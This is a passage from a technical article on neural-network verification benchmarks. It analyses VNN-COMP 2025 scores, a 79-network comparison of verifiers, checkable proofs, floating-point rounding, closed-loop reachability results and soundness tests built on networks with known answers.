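| Collins RUL CNN (remaining life of aircraft parts) | 6 | 400–800 listed, but 2–16 in the robustness instances |
| Dist Shift (distorted handwritten digits) | 3 | 792 listed, but probably 8 |
| LinearizeNN | 6 | 4 |
| SAT ReLU | 3 | 2–100 |
| TLL Verify Bench | 5 | 2 |

Two of the listed input counts probably overstate how many inputs vary. Dist Shift's 792 inputs seem to be the 784 pixels of a digit and eight numbers that control the distortion. Each instance fixes the image, so only the eight numbers should vary. The Collins RUL networks take hundreds of sensor values, but the proposers describe robustness properties in which only 2 to 16 of them vary.

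Having few varying inputs is therefore associated with saturation but doesn't guarantee it. At most six inputs vary in cersyve, yet NeuralSAT solved only 83% of the instances and PyRAT 67%. In NN4Sys, where up to 308 inputs vary, only α,β-CROWN solved every instance, and PyRAT solved 21%. MetaRoom is close to saturation despite its 5,376 inputs, with five tools solving at least 95% of the instances. Its camera movements are so small that a verifier may need little or no splitting.

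Saturated benchmarks still count fully towards the total score. CORA earned about 598 of its 987 points (61%) on these seven. NeuralSAT earned 700 of its 1,430 points on them, and α,β-CROWN also earned 700, so the gap between first and second place came entirely from the other nine benchmarks.

### A comparison on 79 networks

Whereas VNN-COMP's teams tune their tools for the benchmarks, König tested verifiers as an ordinary user might run them, with default settings and on a larger collection of networks. It consists of 41 classifiers of handwritten MNIST digits and 38 classifiers of CIFAR-10 images, all taken from earlier verification research. For each network, König chose 100 images and tested local robustness with ε = 0.012, about three steps on the 256-level brightness scale. That makes

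79 × 100 = 7,900 instances.

König then repeated the tests with eight other values of ε, from 0.004 to 0.04, bringing the total to 71,100. Each verifier had up to an hour per instance, and the experiments took about 16 years of CPU time and one year of GPU time.

The study compares eight complete verifiers, five that run on CPUs and three that run on GPUs. Not every tool supports every kind of network, so the most useful comparison is on ReLU networks without max pooling. The table shows how many instances on these networks each tool solved at ε = 0.012.

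| Tool | Hardware | MNIST (of 2,500) | CIFAR-10 (of 2,500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSB | CPU | 358 | 307 |
| Marabou | CPU | 1,001 | 400 |
| Neurify | CPU | 871 | 915 |
| nnenum | CPU | 1,754 | 76 |
| VeriNet | CPU | 1,799 | 841 |
| BaDNB | GPU | 1,188 | 2,332 |
| α,β-CROWN | GPU | 2,247 | 1,828 |
| MN-BaB | GPU | 2,103 | 1,639 |

BaBSB provides the most direct test of whether ACAS Xu results carry over to larger networks. It solved 98.4% of the ACAS Xu problems in the 2019 tests by Bunel and colleagues, but only 14% of König's MNIST instances and 12% of the CIFAR-10 instances. On MNIST, 1,757 of its 2,142 failures were timeouts after an hour, so incompatible software did not cause most of them.

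nnenum's collapse on CIFAR-10 has a different cause. Of its 2,424 failures, 1,400 were software errors and the remaining 1,024 came from running out of memory. König allowed CPU tools 3 GB, whereas nnenum's competition machine had 256 GB. More memory might not have rescued it, since on MNIST a limit of 30 GB mostly replaced memory failures with timeouts. The other four CPU tools also hit errors on at least 1,400 CIFAR-10 instances each, so their results measure compatibility as well as verification strength.

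### How much do verifiers complement one another?

König's main conclusion is that verifiers complement one another, so no single tool represents the state of the art. To measure this, König treats the tools as a portfolio that runs side by side. Let s(V) be the number of instances that at least one tool in the set V solves. The marginal contribution of a tool v is the number that would be lost without it:

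MC(v) = s(V) − s(V without v).

This measure undervalues similar tools. If two tools solve the same 100 instances, removing either one loses nothing, so both have a marginal contribution of zero, even though the portfolio needs one of them. König therefore also computes the Shapley value, which averages a tool's contribution over every order in which the tools could join the portfolio. Here, each tool adds 100 instances when it joins first and none when it joins second, so both have a Shapley value of 50.

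On the MNIST networks, each of the five CPU tools solved between 16 and 26 instances that the other four missed. On CIFAR-10, the five together solved 972 instances, but no instance was solved by all five. Among the GPU tools, BaDNB solved 250 CIFAR-10 instances that neither of the other two solved.

The practical gain can be small, however. Splitting the hour between nnenum and VeriNet raises the MNIST total from VeriNet's 1,799 to 1,817, or 1%. Pairing Neurify with VeriNet raises the CIFAR-10 total from 915 to 963, or 5%. Some of König's large relative figures also represent small counts. On MNIST, MN-BaB accounts for 69% of the GPU tools' combined marginal contribution, but that is 18 instances out of 2,500.

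The GPU tools solved about 96% of their CIFAR-10 instances by finding a counterexample, so their totals mainly measure how well each tool searches for violations. If only proofs count, BaDNB still leads with 86, followed by α,β-CROWN with 61 and MN-BaB with 16. König reports that most of the errors α,β-CROWN returned on these networks were undefined, so part of BaDNB's advantage may come from better compatibility.

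The ranking of the tools also depends on ε, which limits how much the image can change, and a comparison at one small ε would have made Marabou look unnecessary. On MNIST, most of the other CPU tools were far ahead of Marabou at small ε, but it matched or beat some of them at large ε. Over all nine values of ε, Marabou solved 784 MNIST instances that no other CPU tool could. Of the other four tools, only Neurify had a higher count of unique instances on either dataset, with 1,059 on CIFAR-10.

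### Is the ranking stable anyway?

Arguably, all this makes little difference because α,β-CROWN wins almost everywhere. The 2025 results give this considerable support. When the organisers allowed a small tolerance in checking counterexamples, α,β-CROWN had the best or joint-best score on every regular benchmark, for a perfect total of 1,600. Removing the seven saturated benchmarks from the official ranking also leaves all seven tools in the same order.

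König's analysis of the 2022 competition supports the same conclusion for GPU tools. α,β-CROWN solved the most instances in all three network categories, and the other tools solved almost none that it missed. König attributes the difference from the 79-network study mainly to the competition's smaller and less varied set of networks, which included only 17 for testing local robustness.

On convolutional and residual networks in 2022, the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 312 instances, and Marabou, a CPU tool, solved 122. But Marabou solved 36 that no other tool did, compared with 15 for α,β-CROWN.

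ACAS Xu wasn't among the scored benchmarks in 2022, but results on other simple fully connected networks that year also made the tools look much more alike than they were. PeregriNN, a CPU verifier, solved 89% as many instances as α,β-CROWN on fully connected networks but only 18% as many on convolutional and residual ones. For nnenum, the figures were 92% and 26%.

The ranking below first place changes considerably from year to year. The table shows the places of the six tools that Brix and colleagues list for 2024 and that also competed in 2025.

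| Tool | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1 |
| PyRAT | 2 | 3 |
| nnenum | 4 | 6 |
| NNV | 5 | 5 |
| CORA | 7 | 4 |
| NeuralSAT | 8 | 2 |

Excluding α,β-CROWN, seven of the ten pairs of tools swapped order within a year. Both the tools and the benchmarks changed in that time, so we can't tell which caused the swaps. Still, a tool's low place one year is poor evidence about its place the next year.

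Even the winner's margin depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. The α,β-CROWN team proposed or co-proposed four of the 16 regular benchmarks in 2025: CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet, NN4Sys and SoundnessBench, which tests whether tools make false claims. α,β-CROWN beat NeuralSAT by 137 points overall, but on the other 12 benchmarks the scores were

α,β-CROWN: 1,199

NeuralSAT: 1,178.

About 85% of the lead therefore came from the four benchmarks that the winning team had helped to create, and without them the two tools would have been almost level. This doesn't show that the team chose the benchmarks to favour its own tool. They are among the hardest in the track, and NeuralSAT also lost points on two of them for wrong answers.

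## What are small networks still good for?

Some of the networks that engineers want to verify are small. A controller, for example, may need only a few measurements, such as a position and a speed. Results on small networks are useful for these cases, though they are weak evidence about image classifiers. At this size, researchers can also attempt stronger guarantees, such as a proof that a separate program can check, or an analysis of the network together with the machine it controls.

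### Safety certificates, stability and maintenance

The cersyve benchmark covers nine common control tasks, whose states consist of two to six numbers. Its networks have 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. Each one combines a control policy, a model of how the system moves and a safety certificate, which marks some of the states as safe. Kaulen and colleagues list two properties that a verifier must prove over the whole state space:

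constraint satisfaction: no state marked as safe breaks the safety constraint

forward invariance: from any state marked as safe, the system moves only to states marked as safe.

A car that approaches a wall at v metres per second and can brake at 2 metres per second squared needs v²/4 metres to stop. At 4 metres per second and one metre from the wall, it hasn't hit anything, but it needs four metres to stop. A certificate that marks this state as safe can satisfy the constraint but fails forward invariance. If the certificate marks only states at least v²/4 metres from the wall as safe, and the controller brakes in time, the car never leaves the safe set. This guarantee has no time limit, even though the verifier analyses only a single step.

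On cersyve, the tools had more trouble finding proofs than counterexamples. In 2025, four tools found all six counterexamples among its 12 instances, but only α,β-CROWN and CORA found all six proofs, and CORA also gave a wrong answer. NNV and SobolBox found no proofs.

LSNC-ReLU, the drone-control benchmark, is about stability. Engineers often prove stability with a Lyapunov function V, which works like a measure of energy. It is zero when the drone is where it should be and positive everywhere else. If V falls at every step, the drone settles down again after a disturbance such as a gust of wind. The central condition is

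for every state x in the region: V(next state) < V(x).

Each instance covers a ring, c₁ < V(x) < c₂, with randomly chosen limits, so a proof for one ring doesn't establish stability everywhere. The benchmark also replaces the drone's equations of motion with a small ReLU network that approximates them. A proof therefore applies to that network, and an engineer would still have to account for the approximation error.

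Collins Aerospace proposed three networks, with 60,000 to 262,000 parameters, that estimate the remaining life of an aircraft component from a series of sensor readings. An airline could use these estimates to replace a part when it wears out instead of on a fixed schedule. The robustness properties limit how much the estimate may change when 2 to 16 readings change by 5% to 40%, so that sensor noise can't make a failing part look sound. The monotonicity properties shift readings by 5% to 20% and require the estimate to move in the right direction, so that, for example, signs of greater wear don't lengthen the predicted life. Other properties require the estimate to stay within an expected range under given conditions.

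Six tools agreed in 2025 that 39 of these properties hold and 23 fail. An engineer could use that result even though the benchmark no longer distinguishes between the tools.

These examples support verifying small networks for their own sake, but they don't show how common such networks are in practice. Cersyve uses standard control tasks, and Collins Aerospace presents its networks as a realistic case for future avionics. Kaulen and colleagues don't report that anyone has deployed either kind of network.

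### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier can contain bugs, and its "verified" verdict is hard to check from outside. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of Marabou that produces a proof for a separate checker.

The toy network from the first section shows what such a proof contains. The property was y > −5, so a counterexample would need y ≤ −5. In the case where x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, the network satisfies

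y + a + b = 0

x₁ + x₂ − a = 0.

Adding the two equations gives

y + b + x₁ + x₂ = 0.

But y is at most −5, b is zero, and x₁ and x₂ are at most 2, so the left side is at most −1 and can't equal zero. This case therefore contains no counterexample. The proof only has to record how many times to add each equation, as a list of numbers called a proof vector. The Farkas lemma guarantees that such a vector exists whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution. The checker does the addition and confirms that the result is impossible. It then does the same for x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 and confirms that the two cases cover every input.

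Real proofs are much longer. Marabou also derives tighter bounds on individual neurons during its search, and each of these intermediate results, or lemmas, needs its own proof vector. Many of the lemmas are unnecessary, so Isac and colleagues trace each contradiction back to the lemmas it uses and delete the rest. They also remove lemmas that a contradiction uses but doesn't need. For example, if the left side of an equation is at most −2 with a certain lemma and at most −1 without it, the contradiction still holds without that lemma.

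The table shows the average effect on four benchmarks from VNN-COMP. The CORA tests use one handwritten-digit classifier and split each robustness property into nine, one for each wrong digit.

| Benchmark | ReLUs per network | Proof vectors, before → after | Checking time in seconds, before → after | Extra verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 300 | 302,021 → 52,890 | 66 → 8 | 11% |
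| cersyve | 65–198 | 163,592 → 51,284 | 14 → 3 | 7% |
| CORA (part) | 1,750 | 49,202 → 8,820 | 1,633 → 266 | 24% |
| safeNLP | 128 | 55,067 → 10,119 | 6 → 1 | 2% |

Shorter proofs also let Marabou solve more instances. On 180 ACAS Xu instances, with five hours and 16 GB of memory for each, the original version solved 123 and ran out of memory on the other 57. Deleting unused lemmas raised the total to 151, and the remaining 29 ran out of time rather than memory. The best verifiers in VNN-COMP solve every ACAS Xu instance in under two minutes, so verification with checkable proofs is still much slower.

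The time needed to check a vector rises quickly with network size. Before the deletions, it took about 0.2 milliseconds on ACAS Xu and 33 milliseconds on the CORA network, 150 times as long for a network with six times as many ReLUs. One reason is that a vector needs an entry for every equation in the network, and a larger network has more equations.

Isac and colleagues say that they included every VNN-COMP benchmark on which the proof-producing version of Marabou reasonably scales. Other tools may have a different limit. The NeuralSAT team has also published work on generating and checking proofs. But the fastest verifiers rely on linear bounds for ReLUs, which Isac and colleagues expect to be harder to include in a proof because it would have to justify every bound.

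### Verifying the code that runs

Even a checked proof usually ignores rounding, which can make a program's result depend on the order of its operations. In 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000, so

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1.

Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give an example from an activation function called SoftSign:

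softsign(x) = x / (|x| + 1).

Over the real numbers, the function always increases with x. In 32-bit arithmetic, x = 15 gives 0.9375, but x = 15.00000286 gives about 0.93749994, which is smaller. A correct proof that the function never decreases over the real numbers would therefore not hold for the program.

PyRAT's developers say that its bounds allow for rounding. Manino and colleagues try to go further by verifying the C code itself, with general-purpose tools normally used to find bugs in programs such as device drivers. They built 912 test problems, ranging from single activation functions to complete networks with up to 170,000 parameters, and ran eight software verifiers on them.

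On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of the problems and a wrong one on 3%, so more than one in five of their verdicts were wrong. They couldn't reliably handle more than one layer at a time. Supplying the code for missing mathematical functions such as tanh barely helped.

A single layer can still be a difficult test for a verifier. A benchmark made only of large networks would mostly produce timeouts and wouldn't show whether a tool handles one activation function correctly. If a network has a single 32-bit input, researchers can find the right answer by trying all 4.3 billion possible values.

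### The network and the system around it

Proofs about the ACAS Xu networks alone can't show that an aircraft will avoid a collision, because that also depends on its speed, the pilot's response and every later piece of advice. Closed-loop verification includes these factors. A tool starts with a set of possible states, bounds the controller's output over that set, and works out which states the system could reach before the controller acts again. It then repeats the process from those states.

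*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools did on 12 such problems. One is VerticalCAS, which is related to ACAS Xu but tells pilots to climb or descend rather than turn. It consists of nine networks, one for each previous advisory, each with three inputs and 100 ReLUs.

In the test scenario, the intruder is 129 to 133 feet below the ownship, which is descending towards it. The vertical distance must stay above 100 feet at each of the next ten one-second steps. When a network advises against descending, the pilot may choose among several upward accelerations. CORA and CROWN-Reach, a tool from the α,β-CROWN developers, tested two kinds of pilot and reached the same verdicts:

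| Initial descent (feet per second) | Pilot always picks the middle acceleration | Pilot always picks the worst acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | verified | verified |
| 22.5 | verified | falsified |
| 25.5 | falsified | falsified |
| 28.5 | falsified | falsified |

At 22.5 feet per second, the networks are the same in both columns and only the pilot differs. The effect is easy to reproduce. If the ownship starts 129 feet above the intruder and accelerates upwards at a feet per second squared from the start, the distance after three seconds is

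129 − 3 × 22.5 + ½ × a × 3².

The middle acceleration for "do not descend" is about 9.4, which leaves 104 feet. The weakest is about 8.05, which leaves only 98.

At 28.5 feet per second, no network could have passed. Even the strongest permitted acceleration, about 10.7, leaves

129 − 2 × 28.5 + ½ × 10.7 × 2² ≈ 93 feet

after two seconds. At 25.5 feet per second, the same calculation gives just under 100. These failures come from the starting position and the limits on the pilot's response, so retraining the networks wouldn't help.

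The requirement is also stricter than avoiding a near collision. The scenario runs from 25 seconds to 15 seconds before the aircraft lose their horizontal separation. But the full requirement covers every choice the pilot might make, and the two tools tested only fixed rules for those choices. Their proofs therefore leave out a pilot who reacts weakly at one moment and strongly at the next.

Whether a controller meets its specification can also depend on how often it updates its output. In a problem about balancing a pendulum, CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved that the controller meets its specification when it updates every 0.05 seconds. The fourth tool, immrax, analyzed the same network and pendulum but modeled the controller as responding continuously, and it found a violation.

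Some closed-loop problems are now easy. All four tools needed less than four seconds to prove that a car with a neural cruise controller keeps a safe distance for five seconds after the car ahead brakes. Others are difficult even though none of the networks has more than about a thousand neurons. Any error in the computed set of reachable states carries over into the next step. If each step made the set 1% too wide, it would be 1.6 times its true width after 50 steps and 145 times after 500.

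Balancing a pole on a cart requires 500 steps. Only CORA reported a proof, after reducing each starting range to 40% of its width, which leaves less than 3% of the original set. CORA needed 33 seconds for a drone with 12 state variables. CROWN-Reach divided the drone's starting states into 1,024 boxes and took 58 minutes, while JuliaReach succeeded only with starting ranges a hundredth as wide. No tool settled a spacecraft-docking problem in which the permitted speed depends on the distance to the other craft.

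Training can also greatly affect how long verification takes. For a robot that has to avoid an obstacle, CORA took 412 seconds to verify a controller with standard training and 2.3 seconds to verify one of the same size trained on sets of states. Even a small controller can therefore be hard to verify, but designers who want a proof can train it in a way that makes verification easier.

### Regression tests and claims about scale

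Developers also need small benchmarks to check that a change to their verifier hasn't broken anything. ACAS Xu suits this because the leading tools agree on every verdict and a fast one such as nnenum could run the whole set in about ten minutes.

Reusing the same problems also makes progress visible. Sasaki and colleagues kept the 12 problems and the hardware from the previous year. JuliaReach's time on one double-pendulum problem fell from 40 minutes to 14 after its developers rewrote part of their code. Manino and colleagues report that most software verifiers improved dramatically on neural network code between 2023 and 2024, after the release of an earlier version of their benchmark. The gains after the 2025 version were smaller.

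None of this is evidence that a method scales. A faster proof on cersyve may come from better input splitting, which helps little on images. Closed-loop results have a similar limit. Sasaki and colleagues call the networks in their problems fairly simple compared with some that verifiers can analyse in isolation, and they ask for larger ones.

A small benchmark can still be the right choice for a new kind of guarantee if the researchers say where their method stops working. Isac and colleagues do this by explaining how they selected their benchmarks. Only four of the 25 benchmarks in the 2025 competition met their condition, and they used only part of one of those.

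## Can the verdicts and scores be trusted?

The organisers of VNN-COMP can check a "falsified" verdict by running its counterexample, but they accept a "verified" verdict if no tool finds a counterexample. In 2025 some of the "verified" verdicts were almost certainly wrong. The published scores also depend on how the organisers treat rounding. When they relaxed one check by a millionth, one tool's score on one benchmark fell from 100 to 0.

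### When no tool finds a counterexample

Kaulen and colleagues acknowledge that VNN-COMP generally lacks ground truth, meaning correct verdicts known independently of any verifier. Troxell and colleagues write that the organisers settle some disagreements by majority vote, but under the 2025 rules only a valid counterexample can settle one. A false "verified" verdict therefore earns full points unless another tool finds such a counterexample.

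How likely this is depends on how many tools are looking. Suppose a property is false and each tool has an 80% chance of finding a counterexample, independently of the others. The chance that they all miss it is

one tool: 0.2 = 20%

three tools: 0.2³ = 0.8%.

Real tools aren't independent, because many of them search in similar ways. Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best verifiers are converging on one method, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound and runs on GPUs. Two such tools may agree on a verdict because they make the same mistake.

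Fewer tools tend to produce results on larger networks, which leaves fewer results to compare. In 2025, seven tools settled at least one instance on ACAS Xu, five did on CIFAR-100, four on VGG-16 and three on the vision transformers. Small networks can have the same problem. The drone-control networks in LSNC-ReLU are tiny, but α,β-CROWN was the only tool with any results, and its own team had proposed the benchmark. Its 68 proofs had no independent support until Vibecheck also found 68 in 2026.

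On the object-detection benchmark, YOLO, NNV reported 71 of the 72 instances as verified and α,β-CROWN reported 61. No tool found a counterexample. NNV received 100 points and α,β-CROWN 85.9. NNV's extra verdicts may be correct, but without ground truth, nothing in the results confirms them.

The scoring rules can even reward guessing. With 10 points for a correct verdict and a penalty of 150 for a wrong one, answering "verified" without a proof pays on average if

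10 × (1 − q) − 150 × q > 0, which means q < 1/16,

where q is the chance that the guess brings a penalty. On the vision transformers, q was close to zero because of how the proposers had filtered the images, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers for this reason. None of this is evidence that a team guessed, but a bug that makes a tool say "verified" too often could raise its score.

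The penalty for wrong verdicts is also limited, because a tool with negative points on a benchmark scores zero there, the same as if it had not been entered. Wrong verdicts therefore don't lower the score of a tool that has no correct ones on that benchmark.

### NNV on CIFAR-100

At least 19 of NNV's "verified" verdicts on CIFAR-100 conflict with counterexamples from α,β-CROWN. NNV left only 10 of the 200 instances undecided, so its verdicts also conflict with at least 15 of the 25 counterexamples that PyRAT found and at least 15 of the 25 that NeuralSAT found.

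The organisers published two sets of scores. For the first, they accepted a counterexample only if it violated the property when they ran it on their own machine. For the second, they allowed a tolerance of 10⁻⁶.

| Tool | Verified claims | Counterexamples | Score, exact check | Score, with tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNV | 190 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN | 100 | 29 | 67.9 | 100 |
| PyRAT | 61 | 25 | 45.3 | 66.7 |
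| NeuralSAT | 87 | 25 | 27.4 | 40.3 |
| CORA | 0 | 10 | 5.3 | 7.8 |

With the tolerance, the organisers counted 19 of NNV's verdicts as wrong, so its points fell from 1,900 to

171 × 10 − 19 × 150 = −1,140.

The other four tools gave the same answers and earned the same points in both cases. The organisers divide each tool's points by the best result on the benchmark, and the four scores rose only because that result dropped from 1,900 points to 1,290. One tool's false claims can therefore lower every other tool's score.

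NNV has a method based on conformal prediction, which runs the network on sampled inputs and uses the results to put an upper bound on how often a new sample is likely to behave differently. A counterexample may still exist despite this guarantee. If 1,000 random inputs show no violation, you can be 95% confident that violations make up less than about 0.3% of the input set, but a counterexample may occupy a far smaller share.

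This could explain the false verdicts, but Kaulen and colleagues don't say whether NNV used the method on CIFAR-100. NNV took between 74 and 80 seconds on every instance it reported as verified, whereas α,β-CROWN took from 7 seconds to nearly a minute or more. NNV therefore seems to have done a fixed amount of work each time, as a sampling method would, but other methods could produce the same pattern.

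### SoundnessBench

The correct verdicts were known in advance for SoundnessBench, unlike for CIFAR-100. Following earlier work by Zhou and colleagues, the α,β-CROWN team built all 50 SoundnessBench instances to have a counterexample, so any "verified" verdict is wrong.

The difficulty is to hide the counterexample well enough that a quick search won't find it. A network with one input x between 0 and 1 shows how this can work:

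y = 1,000 × [max(0, x − 0.499) − 2 max(0, x − 0.5) + max(0, x − 0.501)].

The output is zero almost everywhere but rises to 1 in a narrow spike at x = 0.5, so the property y < 0.5 fails on only 0.1% of the range. The gradient can't guide a search to the spike, because the output is flat everywhere else. If a violation also required a second input to fall in an equally narrow range, only one in a million points would be a violation. SoundnessBench hides its counterexamples in a convolutional network with 1.7 million parameters and about 12,000 varying inputs.

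Three tools have results:

| Tool | Counterexamples found | False "verified" verdicts | Score, exact check | Score, with tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 50 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| NeuralSAT | 30 | 12 | 84 | 0 |
| CORA | 0 | 18 | 36 | 0 |

Under the exact check, CORA earned 36 points without giving a correct answer. The competition had the ground truth for this benchmark but didn't use it for scoring. If it had done so, both NeuralSAT and CORA would have scored zero under either check. α,β-CROWN's perfect score is less informative than the other tools' errors, because its team designed the test.

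### What the tolerance changed

Every tool has the same number of falsified instances under the exact check as with the tolerance, although a stricter test should reduce the number of counterexamples that tools get credit for. The tolerance only changed whether a counterexample counted against other tools. On CIFAR-100, α,β-CROWN received 290 points for its 29 counterexamples, while NNV received 190 points for claiming that 19 of the same properties were true. The likely cause is that earlier rules, as Ladner and colleagues describe, allowed two contradictory verdicts to both count as correct.

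The largest such conflict was on safeNLP, the sentence-classification benchmark. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 instances and found that 433 of the properties hold. Under the exact check, SobolBox received credit for 795 "verified" verdicts, at least 362 of which contradict α,β-CROWN's results. With the tolerance, SobolBox's penalties rose from 21 to 403 and its points fell from 6,950 to −54,170.

Across the regular track, the number of penalties rose from 62 to 495. These totals also include tools that claimed a violation without supplying a valid counterexample. The effect on the overall scores was much smaller:

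| Tool | Total, exact check | Total, with tolerance | Main causes of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 1,600.0 | CIFAR-100 +32.1 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 1,360.1 | SoundnessBench −84.0, CIFAR-100 +12.9 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 1,218.5 | MetaRoom −31.3, CIFAR-100 +21.4 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 954.6 | SoundnessBench −36.0 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 697.3 | CIFAR-100 −100 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 740.8 | MetaRoom +0.5 |
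| SobolBox | 593.3 | 529.0 | safeNLP −64.4 |

Wu correctly told participants that the only change in the ranking was a swap between fifth and sixth place, which suggests that the order of the top tools is fairly robust. But α,β-CROWN's lead over NeuralSAT grew from 137 points to 240, so the margins are much less reliable than the order.

### Why a counterexample can fail on another machine

The organisers introduced the tolerance because some counterexamples held on one machine but not on another. Rounding makes a long sum depend slightly on the order of the additions, and GPUs and CPUs often add in different orders.

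These differences matter when a counterexample barely violates the property. Between 8 and 16, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are

2⁻²⁰ ≈ 0.00000095

apart. Suppose two classes both score about 10. On one machine the wrong class may lead by a single step of this size, and on another the two scores may be equal or the other way round. A search that stops as soon as it finds a violation can easily end up at such a borderline point.

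The tolerance of 0.000001 is barely larger than one of these steps. For scores between 16 and 32, the steps are twice as large, so even the smallest possible rounding difference exceeds the tolerance. It is therefore loose for a network with small outputs and too strict for one with large outputs.

A tolerance can also penalise a correct proof. If the correct class leads by at least 0.0000005 everywhere in the input set, the property holds, but the relaxed check would accept a point with that small a lead as a counterexample. This may have happened to PyRAT, which lost 31 points on MetaRoom because of two verdicts that the exact check had accepted. PyRAT's developers say its bounds allow for rounding, and if they do, the two proofs may be correct. Neither the exact nor the relaxed scores can serve as ground truth.

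Kaulen and colleagues ask for discussion of how to handle such cases and for research into counterexamples that hold on any hardware. They also plan to explore using known answers as ground truth where a benchmark has them, and they suggest testing soundness more rigorously. The 2026 rules solve only part of the problem, because two contradictory verdicts can still both earn points if the counterexample is borderline.

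### Rounding inside the verifier

A verifier also rounds when it computes bounds. If the true lower bound on a margin is slightly negative and the computed one is slightly positive, the verifier reports that it has proved the property when it hasn't.

A standard estimate shows how large the error could be. When a program adds n numbers in 32-bit arithmetic, the result can be off by up to about

(n − 1) × 2⁻²⁴ × (sum of their absolute values).

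For a neuron with 3,072 inputs whose contributions have absolute values adding up to 10, the upper limit on rounding error in 32-bit arithmetic is about 0.0018. The actual error is usually far smaller because the individual errors partly cancel, but a proof can't rely on this. In 64-bit arithmetic, the limit is about 0.000000000003.

A verifier can guard against rounding errors by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. This keeps the bounds valid but makes them slightly looser, and it may slow the calculations. α,β-CROWN can use 32-bit or 64-bit numbers, and the 64-bit option reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. Troxell and colleagues cite several earlier studies that found bugs or numerical imprecision in verifiers.

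### Logic formulas with known answers

SAT ReLU, which Edoardo Manino proposed, tests for both kinds of error. Its 100 instances come from random logic formulas whose answers are known in advance. The matching property is false for the 50 formulas that have a solution and true for the 50 that have none.

For a formula with v variables and c clauses, the network has v inputs, c + 2v hidden ReLUs and two outputs. The following formulas do the job with exactly that number of neurons. The first output checks the clauses much as in Katz and colleagues' proof, with 1 for true and 0 for false:

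y₁ = 1 − the sum over all clauses of max(0, 1 − (number of true statements in the clause)).

For a negated variable, 1 − x replaces x. The output reaches 1 only when every clause contains at least one true statement.

This isn't enough, because a verifier may also choose inputs between 0 and 1. Take four clauses with two statements each, instead of the benchmark's three:

x₁ or x₂; not x₁ or x₂; x₁ or not x₂; not x₁ or not x₂.

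No combination of true and false satisfies all four. But with x₁ = x₂ = 0.5, the two statements in each clause add up to 1, so y₁ = 1 and the formula appears to have a solution. The second output rules this out:

y₂ = the sum over all variables of [max(0, x) − max(0, 2x − 1)].

Each term is zero when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. At the false solution, y₂ = 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. A counterexample must satisfy both y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0, so one exists exactly when the formula has a solution.

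This encoding also avoids the rounding problem. If y₂ is at most 10⁻⁶, every input lies within 10⁻⁶ of 0 or 1. If the formula is unsolvable, all three statements in at least one clause are then nearly false, so y₁ is close to or below zero, far from the required 1. All the SAT ReLU scores were the same with and without the tolerance.

Only SobolBox made errors on SAT ReLU, with 10 counterexamples and 33 penalties. CORA had a perfect result on SAT ReLU but gave 18 false verdicts on SoundnessBench, so passing one soundness test is weak evidence that a verifier is sound on another kind of network.

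### Networks that are robust by construction

It is easy to make a property false on purpose, but harder to make one that is certainly true and still difficult to prove. Troxell and colleagues use a program called VeriStress-GT to generate true but difficult instances with nine constructions, including one they call "mutually exclusive activation patterns".

Let x₀ be the original input, w a list of weights and γ a positive number. The network computes pairs of values

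p = γ + w·(x − x₀)

q = γ − w·(x − x₀),

where w·(x − x₀) is the weighted sum of the changes to the inputs. It applies a ReLU to both and keeps the larger result. The correct class's score is the smallest of these results over all pairs, and every other class scores zero.

The proof takes two lines. For every input,

p + q = 2γ,

so the larger of p and q is at least γ. Every pair therefore contributes at least its own γ, which is positive, and the correct class always wins.

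A verifier that bounds p and q separately misses this. With one input, w = 1, γ = 0.1 and changes of up to 0.5, both values range from −0.4 to 0.6. Both ReLUs are therefore unstable, and separate bounds allow both to be zero at once. The correct class would then only tie with the others, so these bounds can't complete the proof. The test instances have 100 inputs and up to 128 such pairs, and a smaller γ leaves less room for error.

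Troxell and colleagues ran five verifiers on 225 instances, all of them robust. They used a 32-core server and a time limit of ten minutes per instance. The table shows how many instances each one verified.

| Construction | Instances | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | Marabou | nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutually exclusive pairs | 14 | 13 | 6 | 14 | 2 | 0 |
| Input set just short of the nearest violation | 31 | 19 | 27 | 19 | 19 | 24 |
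| Convex scores, largest at a corner of the box | 22 | 19 | 19 | 19 | 12 | 0 |
| Pairs of ReLUs with different biases | 46 | 36 | 35 | 36 | 34 | 31 |
| First layers that give a constant output | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Convolutional layers that shrink every change | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Linear attention with one dominant item | 18 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Softmax attention with a fixed order of scores | 17 | 17 | 17 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
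| Polynomial activation functions | 22 | 16 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 225 | 193 | 188 | 160 | 122 | 105 |

The paper reports a total of 102 for nnenum, but its results for the separate constructions add up to 105. The gap between the tools is partly due to which networks they can run. Marabou failed with an error or lacked support on 57 of the 225 instances and nnenum on 77, while α,β-CROWN could run them all.

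### The errors that known answers exposed

Marabou reported five violations that don't exist, NeuralSAT two and nnenum one. Troxell and colleagues attribute many of these errors to numerical tolerances. For the construction in the table's second row, they use an optimisation solver to compute r, the smallest change to the input that lets another class's score equal the original class's. Any instance with a permitted change below r is robust, but several verifiers claimed a violation when the permitted change was 0.999 × r. If r is 0.01, the input set ends 0.00001 short of the nearest violation, so a small tolerance inside the verifier is enough to make it report a violation that doesn't exist.

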